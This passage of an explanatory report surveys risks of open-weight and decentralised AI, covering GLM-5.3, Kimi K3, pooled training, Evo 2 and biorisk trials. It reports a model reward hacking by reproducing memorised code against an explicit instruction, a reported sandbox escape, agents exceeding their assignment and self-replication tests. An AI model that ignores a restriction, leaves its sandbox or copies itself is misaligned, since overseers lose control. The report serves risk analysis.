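GLM-5.3 can misbehave without a new owner causing it to. In one set of tests, Irregular inserted flaws into open-source programs and asked the model to find them. According to Pogorelec, code memorised from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. This broke no rule, but it meant that the model was partly comparing the altered program with the original in its training data.

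Irregular then forbade GLM-5.3 to output code from memory. The model repeatedly did so anyway, word for word, and used the code to reach correct answers. Irregular interprets this as reward hacking, in which a model gets the expected result by getting around a restriction that was central to the task. It warns that developers who reward such answers in training may teach models to ignore instructions.

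The instruction may have been hard to follow, because a language model may not reliably distinguish recalling a passage from composing one. This would be an innocent explanation for some of the behaviour, so the finding is weaker evidence of misalignment than the Hugging Face attack, in which agents wrote that they were exceeding their assignment but carried on. It is worrying for users either way, because a model that cannot keep to a restriction is unsafe to use where one is needed.

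Reports about Kimi K3 are harder to assess. In August, Frontier Security, an American research firm, said K3 had escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing software. According to The Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshots AI model breaks out of testing environment researchers say*, AISI had developed the sandbox, and the firm thought other strong reasoning models could probably find the same way out. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) attributes the escape to a configuration flaw that let the model reach the internet. K3 did not try to break into other companies' websites, according to The Star's *China’s top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say* (2026).

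The claim that K3 escaped comes from the firm Frontier Security, not from AISI. AISI and CAISI updated their own assessment of K3 six days after the firm's announcement, and it does not mention an escape. In a separate incident involving closed models and the developer platform GitHub, UK AISI said that no model had left its sandbox, because the institute had deliberately allowed internet access. It still called the incident its clearest real-world sign so far of risks from autonomy and deception. Whether a model "escaped" can therefore depend on how the testers set up the network, and what the model did with its access matters more.

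The K3 incident was mild on that measure, but it suggests that owners cannot rely on K3 to stay inside a badly configured environment. Many people who download the model will have less experience of isolating software than a government laboratory has, and Moonshot cannot switch off their copies.

### Could a released model spread by itself?

A misaligned model would be much harder to contain if it could copy itself faster than people shut the copies down. AISI has tested models on simplified versions of the skills this requires. Their success rates rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, according to its trends report. The institute had seen no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

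The 60% figure does not mean that a model could survive on the internet. Outside a test, a copy would repeatedly have to find computers, pay for them or break into them, install itself, and keep working while their owners tried to remove it. The tests also cover only models released up to October 2025, so they don't directly measure the stronger models of 2026.

Even a high success rate may not be enough. Suppose that each copy manages one attempt to create another before someone shuts it down, and that 60% of attempts succeed. A single copy then leads, on average, to a total of

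1 + 0.6 + 0.6² + 0.6³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 copies,

counting the first, and the spread dies out. If each copy has time for two attempts, it creates 1.2 new ones on average, so the number is likely to grow unless the first few copies fail. How quickly people find and remove copies can therefore matter as much as the model's skill.

Published weights make one step of self-replication easier, because the model does not have to steal them from its developer. Hardware remains a serious obstacle for the best models. Kimi K3 needs at least ten H200s, which would cost $14,400 for 30 days at $2 per chip-hour. A copy would have to earn or steal that much computing power every month, and the hardware's owner might notice. The larger gpt-oss model takes up about 60 gigabytes at four bits per parameter and fits on a single H100, at about a tenth of the cost, but it is much less capable. For now,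 the models most likely to replicate themselves successfully are also the hardest to hide, though this protection will weaken as inference gets cheaper.

A person could also tell a model to spread, much as criminals release computer worms today, so the lack of spontaneous attempts does not mean that models won't spread. This makes deliberate misuse the more likely origin of the first self-spreading model, although the person who released it might soon lose control of it.

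### Misuse and defence so far

In October 2026, the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's open-weight model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson. They add that open models attract hackers because they can run the models on their own machines and adjust the settings.

The number of countries shows that the misuse is widespread, but not how much the model contributed. The hackers might have succeeded with other tools, or with a closed model, since criminals misuse those too. Ding and Anderson also do not say whether these hackers ran a downloaded copy or used DeepSeek's own service, where the company could have closed their accounts.

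Comparisons of reported misuse between open and closed models are likely to mislead. Anthropic can search its records for customers who misuse Claude and publish what it finds. Nobody holds such records for a downloaded model, so investigators usually have to trace misuse back from its victims. If most reports of misuse come from closed providers, this may only be because those providers can detect it.

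The same freedom helps defenders. Hugging Face, for example, used GLM-5.2 after the July attack. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 about as good as leading American models at investigating incidents and finding flaws. Outside researchers also benefit because they can examine and alter an open model without the developer's permission.

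SaferAI criticised GLM-5.2's willingness to help, but the same willingness made the model useful to Hugging Face, whose requests commercial models had blocked. A developer cannot easily make a model refuse only attackers.

The case for accepting this trade-off is much stronger in hacking than in biology. A company can use an open model to find a flaw in its own software and repair it within days. Help with making a pathogen doesn't lead to a vaccine that quickly, and few defenders need such help from a general-purpose model. Careful filtering seems to remove much of that knowledge with little effect on other abilities, so developers who publish weights have a good reason to filter, even though a well-equipped attacker may eventually restore what was removed.

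## Training over the internet: what small groups can build

A small group can download a strong model for free, but only if someone has published it. Otherwise the group would have to train its own, and few groups own the thousands of chips needed. Several start-ups are trying to get around this by pooling chips from many owners and connecting them over the internet.

### Why training chips normally share a building

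The simplest way to divide up a training run is to give each machine a full copy of the model and its own share of the data. Each machine calculates how much each weight should change, the machines average their results, and every copy makes the same update. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the chips update one another several times a second.

Links inside a data centre can carry up to 3.2 terabits a second between machines, while a typical home connection uploads at about 60 megabits. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out what that would mean for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Sending and receiving one update at 32 bits per parameter would take

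2 × (6.71 × 10^11) × 32 ÷ (6 × 10^7) ≈ 7.2 × 10^5 seconds,

or about eight days. The run needed about 235,000 updates, so it would have lasted 5,000 years.

DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), a method from 2023, makes the exchanges much rarer. Each round has four steps:

1. Every machine starts with the same weights, θ.
2. Machine i trains alone for H steps on its own data and ends with the weights θᵢ.
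3. It sends the others only the difference, θ − θᵢ.
4. The machines average these differences, use the average to update θ, and begin the next round.

With H = 500, the machines communicate 500 times less often, and the finished model is only slightly worse.

Compression reduces the traffic further. SparseLoCo, a later version of DiLoCo, sends only the 64 largest values in each block of 4,096. Each value takes 2 bits, plus 12 bits to record its position, so a block shrinks from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146. Each machine keeps most of what it didn't send and adds it to its next update, so it eventually sends small changes too. For a model with 72 billion parameters, an update shrinks from 288 gigabytes to about 2.

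These savings make training less efficient, because the copies drift apart while they train alone. Epoch AI reports that going from one machine to eight reduces performance as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that pattern continued, 10,000 machines would need about six times as much compute as a single data centre to produce an equally good model.

### What the pooled runs produced

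Early training runs over the internet were very small. *Distributed Deep Learning in Open Collaborations* (2021) describes a run in which 40 people trained a Bengali language model with 17 million parameters, partly on free computing services. The model beat two specialised Bengali models.

Three much larger runs followed. The table compares their scores with those of Meta's Llama 2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing gets about 25%. The compute figures use the rule of six operations per parameter per token.

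| Model | Developer | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Prime Intellect | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 32.7% |
| Consilience (2025) | Nous Research | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | Covenant AI | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1% |
| Llama 2 70B (2023) | Meta, in a conventional data-centre cluster | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 65.6% |

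*INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes a 42-day training run on up to 112 H100s, which 30 companies and individuals lent from three continents. The machines trained for 38 minutes at a time before exchanging updates, and in the global configuration they spent 83% of their time computing. Epoch AI estimates that the model was about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a conventionally trained model from the same period that used similar compute. Training over the internet therefore seems to have wasted little compute, and the model was weak mainly because the run was small. According to *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025), Meta had used 16,000 H100s and 15 trillion tokens for its Llama 3 series, which works out to about 600 times INTELLECT-1's compute for the largest model, with 405 billion parameters.

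Covenant-72B is more impressive. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that it slightly beat Llama 2 70B on MMLU but did worse on several tests of common sense. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and Covenant-72B's developers had newer data and methods than Meta had then, so the result doesn't show that pooled training is as efficient as training in a data centre. Covenant-72B was trained with about a thousandth of the compute that Epoch estimates for Grok 4.

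The communication time given in the Covenant report is puzzling. Lidin and colleagues report that training paused for 70 seconds of communication after every 20 minutes. But downloading 20 updates of 2 gigabytes each would take over ten minutes at the 500 megabits a second they assume. With pauses that long, the chips would have spent about two-thirds of their time computing, not the reported 94.5%. The method would still work, but more slowly.

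### How anonymous the contributors are

Prime Intellect approved everyone who contributed to INTELLECT-1, but anyone could join the Covenant run without permission and earn rewards through a blockchain called Bittensor. At least 70 participants contributed over the course of that run, with an average of 17 contributing to each update.

Strangers can make mistakes, copy one another's work or sabotage the model. Covenant AI therefore used a program called a validator to test a sample of the submitted updates on small batches of data. It checked whether an update improved the model, and whether it helped more on the data assigned to that participant than on other data. A participant whose update failed the second check had probably not done the assigned work and lost points. The system also scaled down unusually large updates so that no single participant could dominate.

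These contributors had far more computing power than most hobbyists. Each needed at least eight B200s, which are expensive data-centre chips, so a full round of 20 contributors used at least 160. The start-ups are funded companies rather than volunteer groups. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) estimate in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that six companies in this field had raised about $145 million in total.

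Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates several sites, from decentralised training, in which a community provides the chips and nobody is in charge. They warn that there might be no way to shut down a fully decentralised run. No run was fully decentralised when they wrote, and Covenant's was not either. It relied on the validator and on storage from Cloudflare, a large internet company, so a government that wanted to stop it could have approached the operators of either, though this would not have helped once Covenant AI published the weights.

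### Why reinforcement learning suits pooled chips better

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out than pre-training, where each machine's next step depends on what the others have learned. Most of the work in reinforcement learning is generating many separate attempts at a problem. A contributor needs a recent copy of the model and a list of problems, and sends back only text and proof that the work was done.

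Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 over the internet, starting from QwQ-32B, an existing open-weight reasoning model. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) explain in *INTELLECT-2* that anyone could contribute by generating answers to mathematics and programming problems. A trusted central cluster trained the model on these answers and then sent out the new weights. Sending them took about 14 minutes, so contributors worked with weights that were at least two updates old. In earlier tests on a small model, even a delay of four updates did no visible harm.

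Generating answers took about 4.5 times as much compute as training on them, so most of the work could run on other people's machines, including consumer graphics cards. To catch contributors who secretly used a model that needed less compute, the software recorded a fingerprint of the model's internal calculations. A trusted checker could verify the fingerprint up to 100 times faster than the contributor produced the answer.

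INTELLECT-2 scored only slightly higher than QwQ-32B in mathematics, with 78.8% against 76.6% on the 2024 AIME competition and 64.9% against 64.8% on the 2025 one. It got slightly worse at following instructions. Kryś and colleagues cite later tests in which it seemed to do worse than QwQ-32B, though they say the cause may be a general problem with reinforcement learning. The run showed that strangers can supply most of the computing for this kind of training, but it is much weaker evidence that they can improve a model that is already good.

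Prime Intellect returned to a single cluster to train INTELLECT-3. Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025, *INTELLECT-3*) started from the base version of Zhipu's open-weight GLM-4.5-Air and used 512 H200s over two months for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and experiments. The model scored 88.0% on the 2025 AIME and beat Zhipu's own finished version by 8% on a programming test. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed in earlier examples, two months on that cluster would cost about $1.5 million.

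Prime Intellect is known for training over the internet, but it made this model by further training another firm's pre-trained model on a conventional cluster. It has continued to work on existing models. In June 2026, it published work on post-training Nvidia's Nemotron 3 and announced that it was joining an Nvidia coalition to develop open frontier models.

Models built this way could also be misaligned. At OpenAI, reinforcement learning had strengthened the cheating that later led agents to attack Hugging Face. A small group that rewards a model for completing tasks could teach it the same habits, and would probably have fewer people and tools to detect them.

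### What a small group can afford

Suppose a group rents 1,000 H100s for 100 days, and each does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The total is

1,000 × (4 × 10^14) × (8.64 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP,

about as much as the final run of DeepSeek-V3. It would cost $4.8 million at $2 per chip-hour, or $7.2 million at $3. The next table does the same sum for several models, using $2.

| Training compute | Time on 1,000 H100s | Rental cost |
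|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 6 × 10^22 FLOP | Under 2 days | $83,000 |
| Covenant-72B, 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 14 days | $660,000 |
| GPT-4, about 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 580 days | $28 million |
| Grok 4, about 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 40 years | $690 million |

As before, these sums leave out salaries, data and failed runs, and a group without experience should expect more failures than DeepSeek had.

The GPT-4 row overstates the difficulty because methods have improved since 2023. Three years of progress at 3x a year would reduce the 580 days to about three weeks. But models stronger than GPT-4 are already free to download, so a group that spent over a million dollars to match it would gain no dangerous ability it couldn't get from one of those models.

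Pooling would spread these costs over many owners and would raise the total a little, because the chips have to wait for one another and the copies of the model diverge. But it would let the group use chips that would otherwise be idle, or whose owners want to help, without having to find a single supplier.

### How far pooling could scale

Epoch AI thinks that training a frontier model over the internet is probably technically feasible, but doubts that anyone will collect enough chips. In December 2025, it estimated that the largest training runs over the internet were about 1,000 times smaller than frontier runs. They had grown about 20x a year since 2020, compared with 5x for frontier runs. Epoch calculated that they would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued.

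Recent growth looks slower than the 20x average. Training compute rose about eightfold from INTELLECT-1 in November 2024 to Covenant-72B in March 2026, or roughly 5x a year. At that rate, the pooled runs would not be catching up. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the 20x average includes the early years, when adding a few dozen participants could multiply the size of a run.

Epoch AI used two other networks to estimate an upper limit on the size of pooled networks. Folding@home, in which volunteers simulated proteins on their own computers, peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 operations a second. That would be enough for a training run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, the size of GPT-4's. Bitcoin's miners own about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI chips could support a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch concludes from these cases that today's pooled networks could grow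 by a factor of 30 to 3,000, but probably won't match frontier training runs this decade.

The lower figure seems more relevant to volunteers, but even that may be too high. Kryś and colleagues warn against applying Folding@home's total directly to AI, because training is a very different kind of work. Miners bought the equipment behind the Bitcoin figure because they expected to profit, and a network that gives its models away would need some other way to reward people on that scale.

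### Who gains from low-communication training

The same methods are useful to the largest firms. The biggest training runs already draw well over 100 megawatts, and getting several gigawatts in one place is hard. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how a developer could spread a 10-gigawatt run over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. OpenAI and Google have trained models across more than one data centre.

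Kryś and colleagues therefore expect the largest firms to stay ahead. If a start-up finds a better way to train over slow connections, those firms can quickly adopt it and apply it to far more chips, which is another example of the performance effect. Small actors also gain something, especially when they further train existing models, which works well over slow connections. An actor could also split a large training run among several cloud providers so that no single provider sees its full size, which would make the run harder to detect.

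Kryś and colleagues also see benefits in wider access. Collectively owned models could limit the power of a few companies, and hospitals or firms could help train a model without sharing their private data. They take no position on whether the benefits outweigh the risks. They suggest that governments may not need to intervene if pooled models stay far behind the frontier and defences keep up.

### Small models on consumer hardware

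Some harmful uses need neither a frontier model nor a cluster. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) estimates how much computing power a person would need for disinformation, targeted phishing, voice-cloning fraud and sexual extortion with fake images. It considers only models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, which take up less than 15 gigabytes at four bits per parameter and fit on a good laptop.

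Puri started from real cases, such as an automated disinformation campaign around the Brexit referendum and an email scam that cost companies millions of dollars. He broke each into the posts, images and recordings it would require, measured the work on an Nvidia V100, an older data-centre chip, and varied uncertain quantities such as message length. One V100 or an Apple M2 Ultra, a desktop chip, could handle most of the estimated workloads. Ten V100s, which he says cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would be more than enough for even his highest estimates.

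This is good evidence that a shortage of chips won't stop such campaigns. It doesn't show that they would succeed, because Puri measured how much material the hardware could produce, not whether anyone would believe it. He cites other studies that partly fill this gap. In one, open models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group. In others, people recognised fake faces or voices only about 60% of the time. But he concedes that nobody has fully proved that models this size can carry out the campaigns he studied. A fraudster also has to find victims, maintain accounts and collect the money, and these steps may limit the damage more than computing power does.

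Small models are improving quickly. Puri used data on more than 5,000 open models and found that the size needed to score 35% on a set of standard tests had fallen about tenfold in a year. Some developers tune their models to such tests, so practical ability may have improved less.

Lower compute thresholds would not solve this problem. Puri found that ordinary work such as predicting protein structures or transcribing calls takes more computing power than any of the harmful campaigns, so a limit strict enough to stop fraud would block this work first. However, police and banks already deal with all these harms. His study does not cover biological weapons or long attacks on computer networks, and the open models that did well in tests of such network attacks, such as GLM-5.3, are far too large for a laptop.

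### Train a model or modify one

A group with $100,000 could rent enough computing power to pre-train a model slightly larger than INTELLECT-1, but that model would be useless for almost any serious attack. The group could instead spend the money on running Kimi K3, which needs ten H200s, for nearly seven months. Removing safeguards costs little by comparison. The training that O'Brien and colleagues used to restore filtered biology knowledge to a small model cost about $68 in chip time. With $1.5 million and the right engineers, the group could attempt something like INTELLECT-3.

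The realistic route for a small group is therefore to modify and run an existing model, as long as other developers keep publishing strong ones. If they stopped, the copies already in circulation would remain but gradually fall behind the frontier. Pooled training might then become the best way for outsiders to build newer models, though present evidence suggests those would be years behind it. A group might also get further by training a specialised model, which can be dangerous in one field with much less compute than a general model needs.

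## Evo 2 and biological models: risk below frontier scale

Evo 2 is a powerful specialised model that reads and writes DNA. A research institute built it with far less compute than a leading chatbot needs. Biologists use it to study genes and disease, but a model that can design working genetic sequences could in principle help someone design harmful ones.

### How a genome language model works

DNA is a long chain of four chemical units, which biologists write as A, C, G and T. A genome language model learns to predict each letter from the letters before it, much as a chatbot learns to predict text. It gives a whole sequence x₁, x₂, …, x_T the probability

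P(x) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1}).

Evolution tends to remove changes that damage an organism, so sequences that work usually look more probable to the model. Researchers can therefore score a mutation by calculating

ln P(mutated sequence) − ln P(original sequence).

A strongly negative score suggests that the mutation is harmful. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues report in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that the model could predict the effects of mutations this way, including those in the breast cancer gene BRCA1, without special training for the task. Evo 2 can also write new DNA one letter at a time.

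Protein models learn only from the roughly 2% of human DNA that codes for proteins, as *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* explains. Genome models also cover the rest, which includes the switches that control genes.

Evo 2 takes DNA rather than English as input and returns more DNA or a score, so a novice can't ask it how to run a laboratory. But its developer also can't train it to refuse malicious requests, because a DNA sequence doesn't reveal what the user intends, so the main protection a developer can put into the weights is to leave out dangerous knowledge.

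### What Evo 2 took to build

The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California, trained Evo 2 with Nvidia and several universities. The largest version has 40.3 billion parameters and learned from 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. According to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code*, these came from over 128,000 whole genomes and other genetic samples. The usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, with one letter as a token, gives

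6 × (4.03 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP,

which is also Brixi and colleagues' estimate. On the assumptions used in earlier examples, that is 65 days on 1,000 H100s, or about $3.1 million in rent. *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* claims that Evo 2 matches the scale of leading text models, but Llama 3.1 took 16 times as much compute and Grok 4 about 220 times as much.

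Another group would need expertise as well as the rent. Evo 2's developers, who included Nvidia staff and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, had to invent a new network design and solve difficult engineering problems. Few biology laboratories could assemble such a team.

Anyone can download Evo 2, because Arc Institute published the weights, the code and the training data. Arc's 2026 update, *Evo 2*, reports over 100,000 downloads of the models on Hugging Face alone and more than 48,000 of the dataset. These figures include repeat downloads, so the number of users is lower. Other researchers have distilled Evo 2 into a compact model for studying how DNA folds, which cut the time and memory needed for that work by a factor of 500.

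### How well the virus exclusion holds

Before training Evo 2, Brixi and colleagues removed the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes humans, other animals and plants, from the training data. They kept the genomes of bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria.

The exclusion worked as intended on the released model. Evo 2 predicted the DNA of the excluded viruses poorly, and its scores did not correlate with how well the proteins of human viruses function. When the developers tried to generate such proteins with it, the results were effectively random. But they warned that further training might undo the protection.

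*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) tested this exclusion on the smaller, 7-billion-parameter version. Further training restored some of the missing abilities, in some cases quickly, and the released model already contained some relevant information. As with filtered language models, the exclusion therefore hinders someone who only downloads Evo 2 more than it hinders a team able to train it further. However, these tests measured predictions on a computer, and a model that predicts a virus's properties better may still be unable to design a working virus.

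Most developers of biological models seem to do less than Arc did. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3% had any safeguard. That figure probably overstates the neglect, because many of these tools do one narrow job and may not need one. Still, a user who finds one model's safeguards inconvenient has many other models to try.

### AI-designed bacteriophages

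The best evidence that genome models can design something functional comes from Arc's 2025 work on bacteriophages. Its researchers used fine-tuned Evo models to design complete genomes and tested 285 of them in the laboratory. Sixteen produced viruses that multiplied and stopped the growth of their target bacteria without affecting unrelated strains. Such viruses might one day treat infections that resist antibiotics.

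A success rate of 5.6% is impressive for whole genomes, and growth in a laboratory dish is much stronger evidence than a benchmark score. But these genomes had only 11 genes each, and Arc describes designing larger genomes as a future challenge. The other 269 designs failed, and only a skilled team with a good laboratory could have found out which designs worked.

Other groups besides Arc have built genome models. *A comprehensive survey of genome language models in bioinformatics* describes megaDNA, a model trained on bacteriophage genomes that generates virus-like genomes with many natural features.

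### Why general compute thresholds miss these models

Training Evo 2 took less than a quarter of the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and a forty-fourth of the threshold in the California and New York laws. The EU's lower tier starts at 10^23 FLOP, but it is meant for models that generate content such as language, so a DNA model probably falls outside it whatever its size.

Governments could set a lower compute threshold for biological models. The United States did so in October 2023, when an executive order required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequences with more than 10^23 operations. The order's general threshold was a thousand times higher. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

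The table shows which models a threshold of 10^23 would cover. The figure for the smaller Evo 2 comes from the same rule as above, and the others are Brixi and colleagues' estimates.

| Model | Trained on | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^23? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 1 | DNA | 1.3 × 10^22 | No |
| Evo 2, smaller version | DNA | 9.4 × 10^22 | Just below |
| xTrimo | Proteins | 6.0 × 10^23 | Yes |
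| ESM 3 | Proteins | 1.1 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Evo 2, largest version | DNA | 2.25 × 10^24 | Yes |

The smaller Evo 2 model is just below the threshold, and a different way of counting compute could put it above. Lowering the threshold further would cover it, but a run of 10^23 FLOP already costs only about $140,000, so the rule would soon cover ordinary university projects too.

Compute is also a poor guide to what a biological model can do. Brixi and colleagues found that training on long stretches of raw genomes from complex organisms gave poor results, so they focused the training data on the more informative regions in and around genes. Two models trained with equal compute can therefore differ greatly in ability. A compute threshold also wouldn't cover someone who fine-tunes a published model.

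Some biosecurity researchers would rather control the data. Most biological data would stay open, and scientists would need approval to use the small part most likely to help make a pathogen more dangerous. This would work for models of any size. The main objection is that defenders need the same data. Anthropic, for example, acknowledges that research on how bird flu adapts to mammals could help scientists recognise a dangerous natural strain early. Open data and models also let other researchers check and build on published work, which is how Brixi and colleagues justify releasing Evo 2.

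Data controls also come too late for virus genomes already in public databases. They make more sense for new laboratory measurements that link genetic changes to dangerous traits, because these are expensive to produce and few people hold them at first.

### Whether novices can use what they get

A person who has downloaded a biological model still needs to know what to ask it and what to do with the answer. A general AI agent might help with the first problem by operating the model. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body, warns that an agent and a biological tool together may have abilities that tests of either alone would miss. Acting on the answer is a practical problem, and there is now some experimental evidence on it.

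Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly divided 153 people with little or no laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with their safety classifiers off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attempted five tasks that represented the main skills needed to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus, and nobody taught them how to do the tasks.

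Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without AI is 6.6%, the rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6% to 17%, so the trial doesn't show that AI made no difference.

Far fewer people succeeded than Hong and colleagues expected, so the trial was too small to reliably detect a doubling of the odds of success. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they saw, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds only about 36% of the time.

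Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner and got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. An analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. However, the researchers chose this analysis only after seeing how few people had finished.

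The models often gave wrong answers when participants needed specific DNA sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

AI helped novices much more with computer-based tasks than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy on a set of biology tests from about 5% to over 17%. The study reports a 4.16-fold increase in accuracy, but that number appears to be a ratio of odds, and accuracy itself rose about 3.4-fold. Anyone predicting laboratory skill from these scores would have expected a much better result than Hong and colleagues found.

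### Materials and skill as barriers

The laboratory trial left out some of the hardest parts. Hong and colleagues provided an equipped laboratory and materials, and participants didn't have to combine the separate tasks into one project. Even with this help, only about 6% of all participants completed the core tasks. If one in ten of those who succeeded could have obtained the laboratory and materials on their own, the figure would be 0.6%. The number of times a model is downloaded therefore overstates how many people could use it to cause a disaster.

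These barriers are weaker against a group than against an individual, since one trained biologist can supply the skill the others lack. Participants in the trial had only eight weeks and could not study the tasks at home, while a determined person could take years. The trial used models from mid-2025, and no laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models appears to have been published.

Experts may benefit more than novices because they can spot wrong answers and ask better questions. In a 2026 test by Anthropic, biologists with doctorates who had AI help scored 0.64 on plans for catastrophic biological scenarios, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, though none of the plans was fully workable. There seems to be no published laboratory trial of experts, a serious gap because they already have the skills that the novices lacked.

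Governments can also strengthen the material barrier directly. Companies that make DNA to order can check both the sequence and the customer, whichever AI model the customer used. As biological models improve, these checks will have to recognise dangerous designs that do not closely resemble anything in nature.

### Scientists who used Claude

In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which working scientists had used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. It believed no company had published such evidence before. Several of the scientists were in state-supported programmes, and Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic withheld names, countries and technical details, and CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* relies on the company's account.

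In the first case, a platform gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. In May, Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application proposing to make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and began sending sensitive requests to other companies' more permissive models.

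A researcher studying bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but only with Anthropic's weakest models, because filters on the stronger ones blocked such work. Anthropic judges that this person got mainly clerical help. In another case, a reseller's customer took about an hour to draft a whole grant application on viruses related to smallpox, using the much stronger Opus 5. The filters allowed the request because its stated aim was to weaken the virus.

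Anthropic's filters also let through most of the work in the last two cases, which concerned toxins that might become either medicines or poisons. The company had designed the filters to keep novices from making known weapons, and they can't reliably detect an expert's intent. Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

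These scientists already had the training that Hong's novices lacked, and some had access to laboratories and dangerous organisms. AI mainly saved them time. The time saved may matter little in any one project, but a state programme that saves time on every project could do much more research.

Anthropic concludes that companies should offer their models' most advanced biological abilities only to users they have vetted. This seems right for closed models, since a provider can judge intent better from a user's known institution than from the wording of a request. But the platform in the first case sent refused requests elsewhere, so vetting by one company does little if another sells similar help to anyone. Vetting can't apply to Evo 2, because anyone can run it without an account.

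## China's 2026 draft export ban and the dispute over open weights

Once a model's weights are public, nobody can vet its users, so a legal limit on who gets the model has to apply before publication. China's choices matter most here because its companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models. In October 2026, the Chinese government proposed export controls on advanced AI, and some Chinese developers became more cautious before any proposed ban took effect.

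### What the draft would ban

On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Twenty-three of them concern AI. The proposal would ban the export of six of these and require a licence for the other 17, according to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026).

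One of the bans covers AI that writes malicious code, alters it to escape detection and can attack critical infrastructure, defence systems or core government networks. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that this ban applies only above certain performance thresholds. Other bans cover models trained on "core data", China's most sensitive legal category of data, and powerful agents used in areas such as defence systems. A separate biomedical entry would ban exporting techniques for genetically enhancing pathogens.

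AI that helps people find software flaws would need a licence but not be banned. That distinction is hard to apply to a general model, which may be able to find a flaw, write the exploit and use it. Jincheng Tongda & Neal think it may matter whether a technology is designed mainly for a sensitive use. If so, the ban might not cover a general-purpose model that happens to be good at hacking, such as GLM-5.3.

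Companies would also need a licence to export the core technology of a "world-leading" model, which includes its weights, source code and training methods. A model qualifies if it meets any one of three conditions:

- its training took at least 10^26 FLOP;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, safety or number of uses.

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found that no released Chinese model was estimated to meet the first condition. The largest training runs used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Four models met the second condition, including Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max.

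The size test catches more models because Chinese developers favour mixture-of-experts designs, which have many parameters but use few of them at a time. Alibaba's newest flagship, Qwen4-Max, has 2.4 trillion parameters and uses 71 billion per token. To reach the compute threshold, Alibaba would have had to train it on

10^26 ÷ (6 × 7.1 × 10^10) ≈ 2.3 × 10^14 tokens,

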